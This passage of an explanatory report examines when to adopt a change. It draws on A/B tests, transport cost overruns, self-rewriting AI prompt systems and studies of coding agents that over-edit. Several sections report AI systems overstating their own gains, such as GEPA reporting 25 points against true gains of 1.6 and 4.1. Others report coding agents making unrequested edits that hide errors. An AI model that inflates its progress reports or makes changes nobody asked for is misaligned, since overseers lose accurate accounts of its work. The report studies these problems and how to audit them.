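| 2 | 2.45% | 2.74 | 1.48% | 0.8% |
| 3 | no change adopted | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.52% | 4.46 | 1.10% | 0.2% |
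| 5 | 5.12% | 2.43 | 2.56% | 1.9% |
| 6 | 1.77% | 2.42 | 1.30% | 0.7% |
| 7 | 3.09% | 2.16 | 1.91% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 6.53% | 3.07 | 2.53% | 1.8% |
| Total | 29.4% | – | 13.2% | 7.7% |

In round 4, almost all of the 1.10% comes from the prior belief that the average proposal is good. With only 19 noisy tests, the estimate of that average has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a true average of zero is quite possible. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their published interval treats the prior as known and so is somewhat too narrow.

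The bar also depends on this uncertain average. If the average proposal really gains 1.02%, the formula for free changes gives a bar of −2.7% in a test with average noise. The company should then have adopted the best safe proposal in round 3, even though it didn't beat the existing instructions, unless it did much worse than they did. If the average is zero, the company was right to adopt only proposals with positive results. The average could also fall over time, since each success makes the existing instructions harder to beat.

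An independent measure, the share of all Ash users who returned the next day, rose by a similar amount, 13.7%, over the same period. Zhu and colleagues do not count this as confirmation, because the app was changing in other ways and the company had not kept any users on the original instructions. With a small permanent control group, they could have measured the total gain without a prior. They ruled this out because company policy forbids leaving users on instructions that staff firmly believe are worse.

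### Cost overruns in large projects

A government builds a given railway only once, but it can compare the final cost with the estimate it approved. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the two for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Costs were on average 28% higher than estimated, and 86% of the projects went over. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. The researchers argued that honest estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and that forecasters would learn from their errors. They concluded that promoters had deliberately understated costs to win approval.

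Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau replied in 2013 that selection alone can produce overruns. A government is more likely to build a project whose cost forecasters have underestimated, because it looks like better value. Their argument also weakens the point about learning, since unbiased forecasters have no general error to correct, even after decades of overruns.

The size of this effect depends on how noisy the estimates are and how selective the government is. Suppose cost and benefit estimates each have typical errors of about 30%, and the true ratio of benefits to costs typically varies between projects by about 60%. If the government builds the fifth of projects with the highest estimated ratios, the typical project built will cost 19% more than estimated and 73% will go over budget, even if nobody has lied. For 86% to go over budget, which is Flyvbjerg's figure, the government would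 have to build only the 2% of proposals with the highest estimated ratios under these assumptions, and the typical overrun would then be about a third.

Selection can therefore explain much of the pattern, but probably not all of it unless governments are very selective or their estimates are noisier than this. It can't explain any of the pattern where officials ignore the estimates when deciding what to build. Both explanations can be true, and a promoter who understates a cost also makes selection worse.

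Engineers with no stake in the outcome could estimate the cost of every proposal before the government chooses, which would help separate deliberate understatement from the effect of selection. Any deliberate understatement should disappear, but the overruns caused by selection would remain. The government could correct for these by raising the budgets of chosen projects by the average past overrun or, better, by moving each estimate toward the average, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. If promoters are lying, a fixed increase may work only until they learn to understate costs by more.

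Eliasson and Fosgerau also argued that cost–benefit analysis is still useful despite such errors. In the example above, the government expects the projects it builds to return about 2.8 times as much per pound as a typical proposal. They actually return about 2.0 times as much, compared with 2.3 times if the government had chosen with perfect information.

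## Whether a bar improves results over many decisions

If a company's decisions don't affect one another, making more of them is no reason to raise the bar for adopting a change. Sudijono and colleagues define the aim of a testing programme as maximizing the total gain from all its tests. A company achieves this by adopting every change with a positive expected gain, however many changes it tests.

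Repetition changes the risk. Suppose the shop considers the bolder redesigns, which are as good as the default on average and free to implement (μ = 0, τ = 1, σ = 2), and adopts every page with a positive estimate. About a third of the adopted pages are harmful, but over 100 proposals the expected total gain is 17.8 orders per 1,000 visitors, and the shop has a less than 1% chance of ending up worse off. If the average redesign is instead half an order worse than the default, the same rule has a 70% chance of leaving the shop worse off after 100 proposals and a 95% chance after 1,000. With many decisions, caution is therefore a weaker reason for a high bar, but a wrong belief about μ does more damage.

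These figures assume that gains add up and that each test uses new visitors. Both assumptions may fail if each adopted change becomes the default that the next proposal is compared with and every round uses the same data.

### Systems that rewrite their own instructions

Some AI systems improve by revising the written instructions that a language model follows to answer questions. The same model, or another one, is given some of the mistakes and writes new instructions. The system scores both versions on a small set of questions, called the selection set, and keeps the new version only if it scores higher. It then repeats the process from the version it kept. Researchers call this greedy acceptance. The system acts on any positive estimated gain and uses the same few questions for every estimate.

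Scores on such small sets are noisy. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) reports repeated scores for an AI agent on 20 office tasks. When the unchanged agent was run again, its success rate fell from 45% to 40% in one case, from 60% to 45% in another and from 55% to 30% in a third. The benchmark's acceptance rule rejects a change only if the score drops, so it keeps changes with no measured gain.

### A test that works like a bet

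ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposed a stricter rule based on a sequential test, which lets the system check the evidence after every question and stop once it is strong enough. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone keeps checking and stops at a favourable moment. The new test avoids this by treating the evidence as a series of bets:

1. The system answers the same question with the old and the new instructions. If both answers are right or both are wrong, it ignores the question.
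2. Otherwise, it bets half of an imaginary stake, which starts at 1, that the new version gave the right answer. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
3. If the stake reaches 20, the system adopts the new version immediately.
4. If the questions run out before that, it keeps the old version.

When the new version is no better, each bet is fair at best, so the stake averages at most 1 whenever the system stops. Its chance of reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the average above 1. This result, known as Ville's inequality, limits the chance of adopting a useless version to 5%, however often the system checks.

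Eight wins in a row raise the stake to 25.6, which is enough to adopt the new version. With one loss, the new version needs ten wins, and with four losses it needs 15. The 5% limit applies to each proposal separately, so 100 useless proposals could still lead to about five false adoptions.

ZayxShawn tried the test on small models from the open Qwen2.5 family, using 40 problems from a school mathematics set for selection and holding out another 120. In one experiment, the starting instructions included a deliberately harmful line, so deleting it would bring a large, known gain. The table shows averages over five runs.

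| Model size (parameters) | Rule | Changes adopted per run | Adopted changes that did not help | Gain in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 |
| 1.5 billion | betting test | 1.0 | 0% | 57 |
| 3 billion | greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 |
| 3 billion | betting test | 1.0 | 0% | 74 |

With the betting test, the system adopted the one real improvement and nothing else. This made no difference to the smaller model's accuracy. The larger model's results varied much less with the test than without it, but five runs are too few to be sure that its average was really higher. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did just as well, but the betting test needed fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

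In another experiment, the instructions had no planted fault and the models' answers were partly random. Greedy systems adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of these did not help on the held-out questions. Systems with the betting test adopted fewer than one change per run. Under greedy acceptance, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter model lost no accuracy overall, even though none of its roughly 13 changes per run helped.

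### Hu and Tang's study

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested whether rules that prevent false adoptions lead to a better final system, and found no such benefit from the rules they tried.

In each of 20 rounds, a model received its current instructions and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions of the instructions. The system scored them on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions, which it reused in every round. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 held-out questions. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer required (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by topic (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

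They first did exploratory runs, scoring every rewrite on the held-out questions. On TREC, 75–100% of first-round rewrites improved on the initial one-sentence instruction. After that, only 4–39% of rewrites were better than the version they would replace, depending on the model and task. On average, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Stronger models were not much better at writing rewrites.

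With proposals this bad, the Bayesian formula gives a high bar. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on TREC, Hu and Tang estimated from a pilot that later rewrites had a mean effect of −9.4 points and a spread of 7.1. If the noise with 16 questions is 8 points, the middle of the range their figures imply, the bar is 9.4 × 8²/7.1², or about 12 points. The new version would have to get two more of the 16 questions right than the old one. With 256 questions, the noise falls to 2 points and the bar to less than 1 point.

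Hu and Tang tested several rules on isolated decisions, with new selection questions each time. The table shows the average change in true accuracy per decision, in points.

| Rule | 16 questions | 128 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | −0.47 | +0.50 |
| Significance test at 5% | +0.06 | +0.49 |
| Betting test | +0.02 | +0.43 |
| Choose on half the questions, confirm on the rest | +0.06 | +0.55 |
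| Bayesian bar set from a pilot run | +0.28 | +0.66 |

With 16 questions, every bar was better than greedy acceptance. The Bayesian bar helped mainly because it made the system act less often. The system adopted a rewrite in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% under greedy acceptance, but in both cases nearly 60% of the adopted rewrites were harmful. With 128 questions, greedy acceptance was about as good as most of the alternatives.

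In the main study, Hu and Tang tested whole runs. They fixed their hypotheses and Bayesian priors in advance and ran each combination eight times. The next table shows the final gain in true accuracy with 16 selection questions.

| Task and model size | Greedy | Bayesian bar | Confirmation step | Test at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.8 | 6.3 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 | 1.8 |
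| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 0.5 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | −4.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Average | 7.2 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 2.0 |

On average, systems with the Bayesian bar finished 2.1 points below greedy ones, with a 95% interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above. Systems with the confirmation step finished 1.6 points below, a difference that could be due to chance. The Bayesian bar did worst on GSM8K, where its prior came from a single pilot run.

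The 5% test reduced gains most on TREC because the system adopted almost no changes there. Across eight runs with the larger model, it adopted one change, compared with 19 under greedy acceptance. The first round supplied 38–54% of the final gain under greedy acceptance, so rejecting a good first rewrite gave up much of the potential improvement.

Greedy systems made much less progress than their scores suggested. Their final scores on the selection set were 13 to 20 points above their true accuracy when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. On Banking77, the score on 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell slightly.

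Using more questions also improved the systems themselves on TREC, but took 16 times as many evaluations. Going from 16 to 256 questions raised the final gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. This helped greedy systems on TREC far more than any of the bars did. There was no clear improvement on GSM8K.

### How a lucky default becomes a hidden bar

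Hu and Tang suggest an explanation they call lock-in. A measured gain is the difference between two scores, so its error is the new version's error minus the default's. The default's error averages zero on fresh questions. But when questions are reused, the default has already won at least one comparison on them, so its score is probably too high.

Suppose the default has a true accuracy of 50% but scores 60% on the selection set. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 55% will score about 55% on average, so it will usually lose despite being better. Greedy acceptance then has a hidden bar of about 10 points, and any explicit bar adds to it. The hidden bar is lower if the rewrite keeps wording that happens to suit the selection questions, because that wording raises the rewrite's score too.

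Several results fit this explanation. When a system replaced a version it had selected earlier on the same 16 questions, it overstated the gain by 5.2 points on average, while a model that assumes fresh questions predicts an overstatement of 9.7 points. In exploratory runs with 256 questions, the share of rewrites that scored above the default fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20, but the share that scored above it on held-out questions fell only to 16%. Most of those late held-out gains were under 1.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero even with 600 held-out questions, so the hidden bar may have blocked few real improvements.

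Hu and Tang also tried drawing new selection questions in every round, which should remove the hidden bar. Over three runs on TREC, the system adopted 33 changes with new questions and 16 with reused ones. The share of harmful changes was 39% with new questions, up from 25%, and the final gain was 14.4 points, down from 21.3. Reusing the questions seems to have protected the system from bad rewrites, but three runs in one setting are weak evidence, and the systems with new questions also had fewer usable rewrites.

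Lock-in may not be the only reason a rule that is good for one decision did badly over a run. The Bayesian bar maximises the expected gain from the current round and does not account for how today's choice affects later proposals. For example, adopting a slightly harmful version lowers the baseline that the next rewrite has to beat.

### Auditing the final result

A system's report of its own progress is easier to correct than its decisions. Hu and Tang compared the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that the system had never used for selection. In runs with 16 selection questions, the reported gain had been 10.8 points too high on average. The comparison removed this bias and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. It took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the system used to choose rewrites.

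An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average true gain in those runs, which was 6.2 points. The audit would need several hundred questions to measure a gain of only a few points. Shrinking the recorded gains requires no new questions. It removed most of the average bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points.

Newer models and other software had the same problem. GEPA, a program that evolves instructions by examining failures, started from instructions that were already good and, with 16 selection questions, reported gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77. The true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Larger selection sets made GEPA's reported gains more accurate but did not clearly improve its results. In longer runs from a simple starting instruction, the same number of evaluations allowed it to try 91 versions with 16 questions but only nine with 256, so the extra search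 may have made up for the noisier scores.

*Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve the proposals rather than the bar. Better proposals raise μ and so lower the bar that the system needs, while a bar can only reject bad proposals. In the study, a coding agent edited the software around a language model. Before each edit, the agent wrote down which tasks it expected the edit to help, and it later compared this prediction with the results. On five benchmarks, the final software completed between 2 and 15 percentage points more held-out tasks than software from an agent that kept no such record. Two of the five comparisons used the best of three candidates on the held-out set, so those scores are probably a little too high. In every case, success rates were still lower on held-out tasks than on training tasks.

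### Why the two studies differ

ZayxShawn's results agree with Hu and Tang's more than their conclusions suggest. ZayxShawn mainly counted false adoptions, while Hu and Tang mainly compared final accuracy. In ZayxShawn's experiment with a planted fault, the 1.5-billion-parameter model also reached the same accuracy under both rules.

Whether a bar improves results also depends on the size of the available gain. Fixing the planted fault raised accuracy by at least 57 points, or about 23 more right answers out of 40. The betting test needs at least eight more wins than losses, so it easily detects a gain that large. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault worth 18 points, or about seven answers, systems with the test gained only 14 points on average. A 5-point gain is only two answers out of 40, and the test would almost always miss it.

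If a new version fixes 10% of answers and breaks 5%, the betting test needs about 500 questions on average to confirm the improvement. The test may never confirm a real improvement if fewer than 63% of the changed answers are fixes, because a loss shrinks the stake by a larger factor than a win grows it, so the stake tends to shrink over time. Smaller bets would solve this but take longer to confirm large gains. ZayxShawn advises against the test where real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one would be worse than adopting a useless change.

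Hu and Tang's exploratory runs included a version of the test that adjusts its bets. With 64 questions on Banking77, where few rewrites helped, the 1.5-billion-parameter system kept its original accuracy with the test, while the greedy version lost 3.6 points. On TREC, the 7-billion-parameter system gained 5.9 points with the test and 15.4 without it. Each result comes from only three runs, and the loss on Banking77 did not recur in the main study.

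The two studies may also have differed in lock-in. Hu and Tang's systems scored each version once on each question and stored the result, so a default that scored well by luck kept its high score. In ZayxShawn's experiment with no planted gain, the models gave partly random answers, so a lucky score would not have lasted if the system scored the default again in each round. This could help explain why greedy systems adopted 13 to 21 changes per run in that experiment but fewer than three in Hu and Tang's runs with 16 questions.

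A third study, *SAGE: A Statistical Acceptance Gate for Self-Evolving Agents* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), did find that a bar improved whole runs. It tested agents that edit a document describing how they should work. (This SAGE is unrelated to the system of the same name that rewrote the chatbot Ash's instructions.) An agent adopts an edit only if the edit fixes significantly more answers than it breaks. The agent can also count each broken answer as worse than a missed fix. If eight answers change, eight fixes and no breaks are enough, but five fixes and three breaks are not, because a fair coin tossed eight times would land heads at least five times 36% of the time.

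Agents with this rule had higher final scores than greedy ones in all 20 combinations of five benchmarks and four models. The comparison favours the new rule somewhat, because Wang and colleagues tuned three of its settings on separate data and the greedy rule has no settings to tune. Even so, the result is good evidence that Hu and Tang's finding does not apply to every system. In some of these tasks, greedy edits broke as many as 43% of the answers that an agent already got right, so a bar had more damage to prevent.

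### What an unchanged model appears to learn

Setting a bar from past results requires knowing how much scores vary when nothing has changed. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on their own answers and put an untrained copy through the same evaluation. The copy answered 200 mathematics problems twice, and between the two runs it appeared to have learned to solve six and forgotten how to solve nine.

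The copy should have given identical answers, because it was supposed to choose the most likely next word every time. Most of the differences arose because the server processed many requests together. When the check was repeated with requests sent one at a time, the number of changed results fell from 16 to 4.

Even a bar based on such a check can be wrong. Some researchers count a problem as newly solvable if a model failed it in all of, say, 128 attempts before training and solved it at least once afterwards. By this standard, the untrained copy gained seven of 25 problems. It had solved each only once, so requiring two successes seemed to remove all the false gains. But across 110 comparisons between evaluations of the same untrained model, the stricter rule still had a false rate of 5.8%. Xu and colleagues needed about nine evaluations of the unchanged model before their estimate of this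 rate settled. A company that chooses its bar from a single control run could therefore set it too low by chance.

Results also vary from one training run to the next. One method of self-training changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points in three runs that differed only in their random seed. ZayxShawn's comparisons use three to five runs each, and the main comparisons in Hu and Tang's study use eight, so small differences between rules in either study could easily be due to chance.

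Xu and colleagues also found that a model's average accuracy can rise even as it gets worse at many individual problems. One self-trained model's accuracy rose by 5.6 points on a set of 1,163 problems, but it could no longer reliably solve 106 that it had solved before. An untrained model would appear to lose about eight. This supports comparing results question by question, as Wang and colleagues do, especially where people depend on the answers that are already right.

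### When small gains add up

The case for a low bar is strongest where a product improves through many small steps. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) argues that most progress online comes from hundreds or thousands of minor improvements. At Bing, dozens of such changes a month raised revenue per search by 10–25% a year. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), gives 2% as the yearly target for Bing's relevance team of several hundred people. Twenty changes that each add 0.1% come to about that much.

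The team at Bing runs thousands of trials a year, and some look good by chance. So once it has a finished version of an idea, it runs a new "certification experiment" on that version alone, and only the new result counts towards the 2%. Bing also repeated a test of slightly different text colours on 32 million users because staff doubted the original result. The gain held up and was worth more than $10 million a year.

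A company can also check its total progress by keeping some users on the old product. Dmitriev reports that Bing leaves 10% of eligible users out of its experiments and changes the group once a year. If such a group also goes without the year's new features, comparing it with everyone else measures the features' combined effect, including any interference between them.

Bing's record is weaker evidence for acting on tiny gains in small tests, because its typical experiment, with about 20 million users, is large enough for a true gain of 0.1% to stand out clearly. The table shows how likely a change with that true gain is to pass each of two bars.

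| Users in the test | Noise | Chance of passing a bar of zero | Chance of passing a bar of 1.96σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.022% | almost 100% | 99% |
| 2 million | 0.071% | 92% | 29% |
| 200,000 | 0.22% | 67% | 7% |

At Bing's scale, the conventional bar discards almost none of these gains. With the same bar, a site with 200,000 users in each test would discard 93% of them. With a bar of zero, that site would keep two-thirds of them, but it would also adopt half of the changes that do nothing and many that are slightly harmful. Whether a bar of zero is worthwhile depends on μ and c.

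The self-rewriting systems had few small gains for a bar to reject. After ten rounds, only about 2% of rewrites in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs improved accuracy by more than 1.8 points. A sixteen-question test could not have identified those rewrites anyway, since each question is worth 6.25 points.

A company that runs small tests could test several promising changes together as a package. Bing's advertising team releases a package of changes every month, after testing each one individually. Twenty changes with true gains of 0.1% each would together gain 2%, about nine times the noise in a test of 200,000 users. The package could still do well if a few of its changes were harmful, and the company would have to build all 20 before it knew whether any were worth keeping.

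## What unneeded small changes cost

Subtracting a penalty from a change's estimated gain makes sense only if the change has a downside that the estimate leaves out. Software is a good place to look for such downsides because a researcher can undo one piece of a finished change and rerun the program's tests. If the tests still pass, that piece gave people more to review and maintain without adding to the measured result.

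### Undoing one edit at a time

Coding agents are AI systems that edit a program's files and run its tests. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) of Microsoft studied 7,660 patches (sets of edits) that solved programming tasks, written by agents running on 18 models. Most of the patches were for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real problems in Python projects. The rest were for tasks in DeepSWE, which are longer and cover five programming languages.

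The researchers divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If a test failed, they counted the block as needed. In one of their examples, a function should return nothing when it receives an empty date, but it raises an error instead. An agent fixes this, but also adds a type check, adds a line of debugging output and renames a variable. The test fails only when the researchers undo the fix, so one of the four blocks is needed.

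On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who solved the problem. Most of the difference was in tests, and outside test files the ratio was 1.09. If all test edits count as extra, tests made up 61% of the extra edits, documentation 13%, comments and formatting 5%, and code 21%. Many reviewers would welcome the tests. When the researchers planted small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%. On DeepSWE, code made up 58% of the extra edits.

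In the average SWE-bench Verified patch, 11% of the code blocks were unneeded. That average is low partly because many patches have only one code block, which counts as needed by definition. In patches with several code blocks, about a quarter were unneeded.

A language model wrote short scripts that ran the code with and without each unneeded block, and 89% of the blocks changed the code's behaviour, for example by hiding an error that the program would otherwise have reported. A reviewer therefore can't skip a block just because it makes no difference to the tests. Only 4% of the unneeded blocks were left over from debugging. The agents wrote most of the others as part of the fix.

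### Whether developers do better

By the same measure, developers' patches had no less unneeded code than agents' patches. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers, and three, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash, left more. On DeepSWE, agents and developers had about the same share of needed code.

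A task's tests don't cover everything a good fix should do, so Goel and colleagues also compared the behaviour of the developer's patch with that of the agent's patch, with and without each apparently unneeded block. For 35.5% of the agents' blocks, the developer's patch behaved like the agent's full patch, so the block probably did something useful that the tests had missed. For 44.6%, the developer's patch behaved like the agent's patch without the block, so the agent had made a change that nobody asked for. Another 11.5% had no effect that the scripts could detect.

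Counting the useful blocks as needed raises the agents' average to 92.5% and the developers' to 97.0%, which puts developers ahead. But this stricter check favours developers because it uses their own patch as the standard. Any developer's block that changes behaviour counts as needed, while an agent's block counts only if the developer made the same change. When the researchers counted every change in behaviour as needed for both groups, agents were slightly ahead again, at 97.8%. So whether agents over-edit more than developers depends mainly on whether an unrequested change in behaviour counts as a fault.

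### Asking for smaller edits, and rewarding them

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by planting the bugs themselves, because they then know the smallest repair. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small errors into each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them. No repair needed to change more than two lines. In one case the right repair changed a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly to check and clean the input. Both repairs passed all five tests.

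The researchers measured the excess edit, roughly the share of the function that a model changed beyond what the known repair required. It averaged 0.195. When they also asked the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average fell to 0.131. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, so making fewer changes seems to have prevented some mistakes.

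The same instruction may do less in a large project. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared 28 systems on SWE-bench Verified. Systems explicitly told to keep patches small changed 209% more lines than developers did, and systems without that instruction changed 191% more. The systems differed in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a test that adds one clause to an otherwise identical request. Systems that repeatedly revised their patches changed 406% more lines than developers did, compared with 96% more for systems that did not.

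Zhu and colleagues also built a charge for excess edits into training. A small model produced many repairs and received a score for each one:

- 0.1 − e if the repair passed the tests, where e is the excess edit
- −0.2 if it failed

The penalty for unneeded changes was so large that a correct repair with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than a wrong one. Even with this penalty, the model fixed slightly more bugs of kinds it had not been trained on.

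| Reward | Repairs that passed | Average excess edit |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Small edits only | 77.5% | 0.070 |
| Both | 78.2% | 0.050 |

In the middle row, a model with no separate reward for correctness still did well, largely because the smallest edit was always the right one. That makes these tasks an easy case for a penalty on excess edits. On real bugs in Java programs, training with both rewards roughly halved the excess edit and left the pass rate almost unchanged, at 7.0% instead of 7.4%. With so few successes, this is only mildly reassuring. A company also couldn't copy this penalty exactly, because it applies only to edits beyond the known repair, and nobody knows the smallest repair for a new bug in advance.

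### Bugs and reviewers' time

Any software change can introduce a bug. According to *RippleGUItester* (2026), 12.2% of 97,347 changes to the Firefox browser did so, even though all had gone through testing and review. The true share is probably higher, because some bugs go unnoticed.

The risk of introducing a fault grows with the size of a change, but much more slowly than the size does. *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes* (Purushothaman and Perry, 2005) examined the history of a telephone company's switching software. Fewer than 4% of one-line changes introduced a fault, and deletions of up to ten lines introduced none. Another version of the study, *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, put the figure for changes of more than 500 lines at nearly 50%. Those changes were over 500 times as long as a one-line change but only about 12 times as likely to cause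 a fault, which suggests that part of the risk comes with making any change at all. Purushothaman and Perry counted a change as faulty if a later bug fix altered the same lines, so they may sometimes have blamed the wrong change.

Newer evidence is less clear-cut. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests (proposed changes that other developers review) that each changed several files. Files from pull requests of around ten files were less likely to be involved in later bug fixes than files from smaller or larger ones. This measure is crude, since later bug fixes involved more than half of all the files. It probably reflects how often people work on a file as well as how many mistakes they made in it.

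They found clearer evidence on attention. Each additional file in a pull request lowered any given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. Ten more files would lower those odds by about 60%, so an unneeded edit can also take attention from the edits that matter.

Developers find over-edited code harder to review. Zhu and colleagues had three experienced programmers compare 100 pairs of correct repairs. Where the programmers reached a decision, they found the repair with less unneeded editing easier to review 95% of the time. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites earlier studies in which large changes delayed reviews and reviewers found fewer of the defects. Delays may understate how much the size of a change affects review effort, because a change can wait for days and then take minutes to read. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*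 (2026) found a closer relationship between a change's size and its number of reviews and comments than earlier work had found between size and time before merging.

Automated reviewers have not removed this burden. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that projects merged average-sized changes faster when GitHub's Copilot reviewed them, but that the speedup was smaller for larger changes.

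The best evidence against large hidden harm comes from a company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers there until April 2026. The added pull requests were larger, each reviewer handled about twice as many, and more of the human reviews were approvals without comment. This clearly burdened reviewers, but the software had not become measurably worse by the end of the study, since neither the share of changes that developers later reversed nor the rate of fixes after merging had risen.

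### What happens when a rule removes edits

If unneeded edits do harm, the obvious remedy is to remove every edit without a demonstrated benefit. Goel and colleagues tried this on SWE-bench Verified with a program that undid each edited code block if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it. They also asked models to justify each edit in a finished patch and drop any they couldn't justify. The table gives results for both methods under the stricter check, except for the first figure in the last column, which is based on the task's tests. The comparison is approximate because the two methods were applied to different sets of patches.

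| Method | Share of unneeded blocks it removed | Share of its removals that were unneeded | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning with tests | 67% | 46% | 89% |
| The model's own audit | 36% | 66% | 98% |
| Removal only if both agree | 27% | 68% | 98% |

Pruning removed most of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed. The 89% of patches that still worked make pruning look safer than it is, because 1,468 of the 2,495 patches had only one code block, which the program never removed. Pruning could break only the other 1,027, and about a quarter of those stopped working.

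The program pruned about 400 unneeded blocks and broke about 270 patches, or one patch for every one and a half unneeded blocks. By this rough calculation, the program's pruning is worthwhile only if leaving an unneeded block in place does at least two-thirds as much harm as losing a working fix, which seems unlikely for most software. The models' own audits removed at least seven unneeded blocks for every patch they broke, so they would be worthwhile even if an unneeded block did only one-seventh as much harm as a lost fix.

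Pruning fails because a block with no measured benefit may still have a real one. Most of the needed blocks that the program removed did things that neither set of tests checked. More thorough tests would allow a stricter rule, just as more visitors let the shop detect smaller gains.

Careful rewriting can work better than deletion. Luo and colleagues trained a small model to shorten finished patches without losing the fix. Patches from four systems had changed an average of 242% more lines than developers' patches. The model cut that excess to 4%, and in almost every case the systems solved at least as many tasks as before. When a stronger general model was asked to shorten the same patches, each system solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks.

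### Unneeded edits and small estimated gains

An unneeded edit adds nothing to the measured result, but it usually belongs to a patch that achieves a lot. A change with a small estimated gain, by contrast, is a whole proposal that scored slightly better than the default. Requiring a minimum estimated gain would not remove unneeded edits, because a patch that fixes a serious bug would meet any reasonable minimum with those edits included. A penalty for the size of an edit would hardly discourage a one-line change whose small gain is mostly luck. It also would not prevent every expensive mistake. Purushothaman and Perry cite a mistaken one-character change that cost a company $1.6 billion.

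None of these studies tested whether a company does better by rejecting changes with small estimated gains. They are relevant to only one part of that question, the cost of acting, c. A software change can introduce bugs and takes reviewers' time, and a score that records only whether the tests pass leaves out both.

The risk of bugs alone could matter to the shop. Suppose a new checkout page has the Firefox risk of 12.2%, and a typical bug does damage equivalent to losing 0.5 orders per 1,000 visitors. The expected damage adds 0.06 to c. With the shop's original prior and noise, the bar rises by five times that amount, from 0.4 to 0.7 for a page that is otherwise free. For a one-line change with a 4% risk, it rises only to 0.5. The shop should include only damage that its test would miss, such as a bug that appears months later, because the estimate already reflects orders lost to bugs during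 the test.
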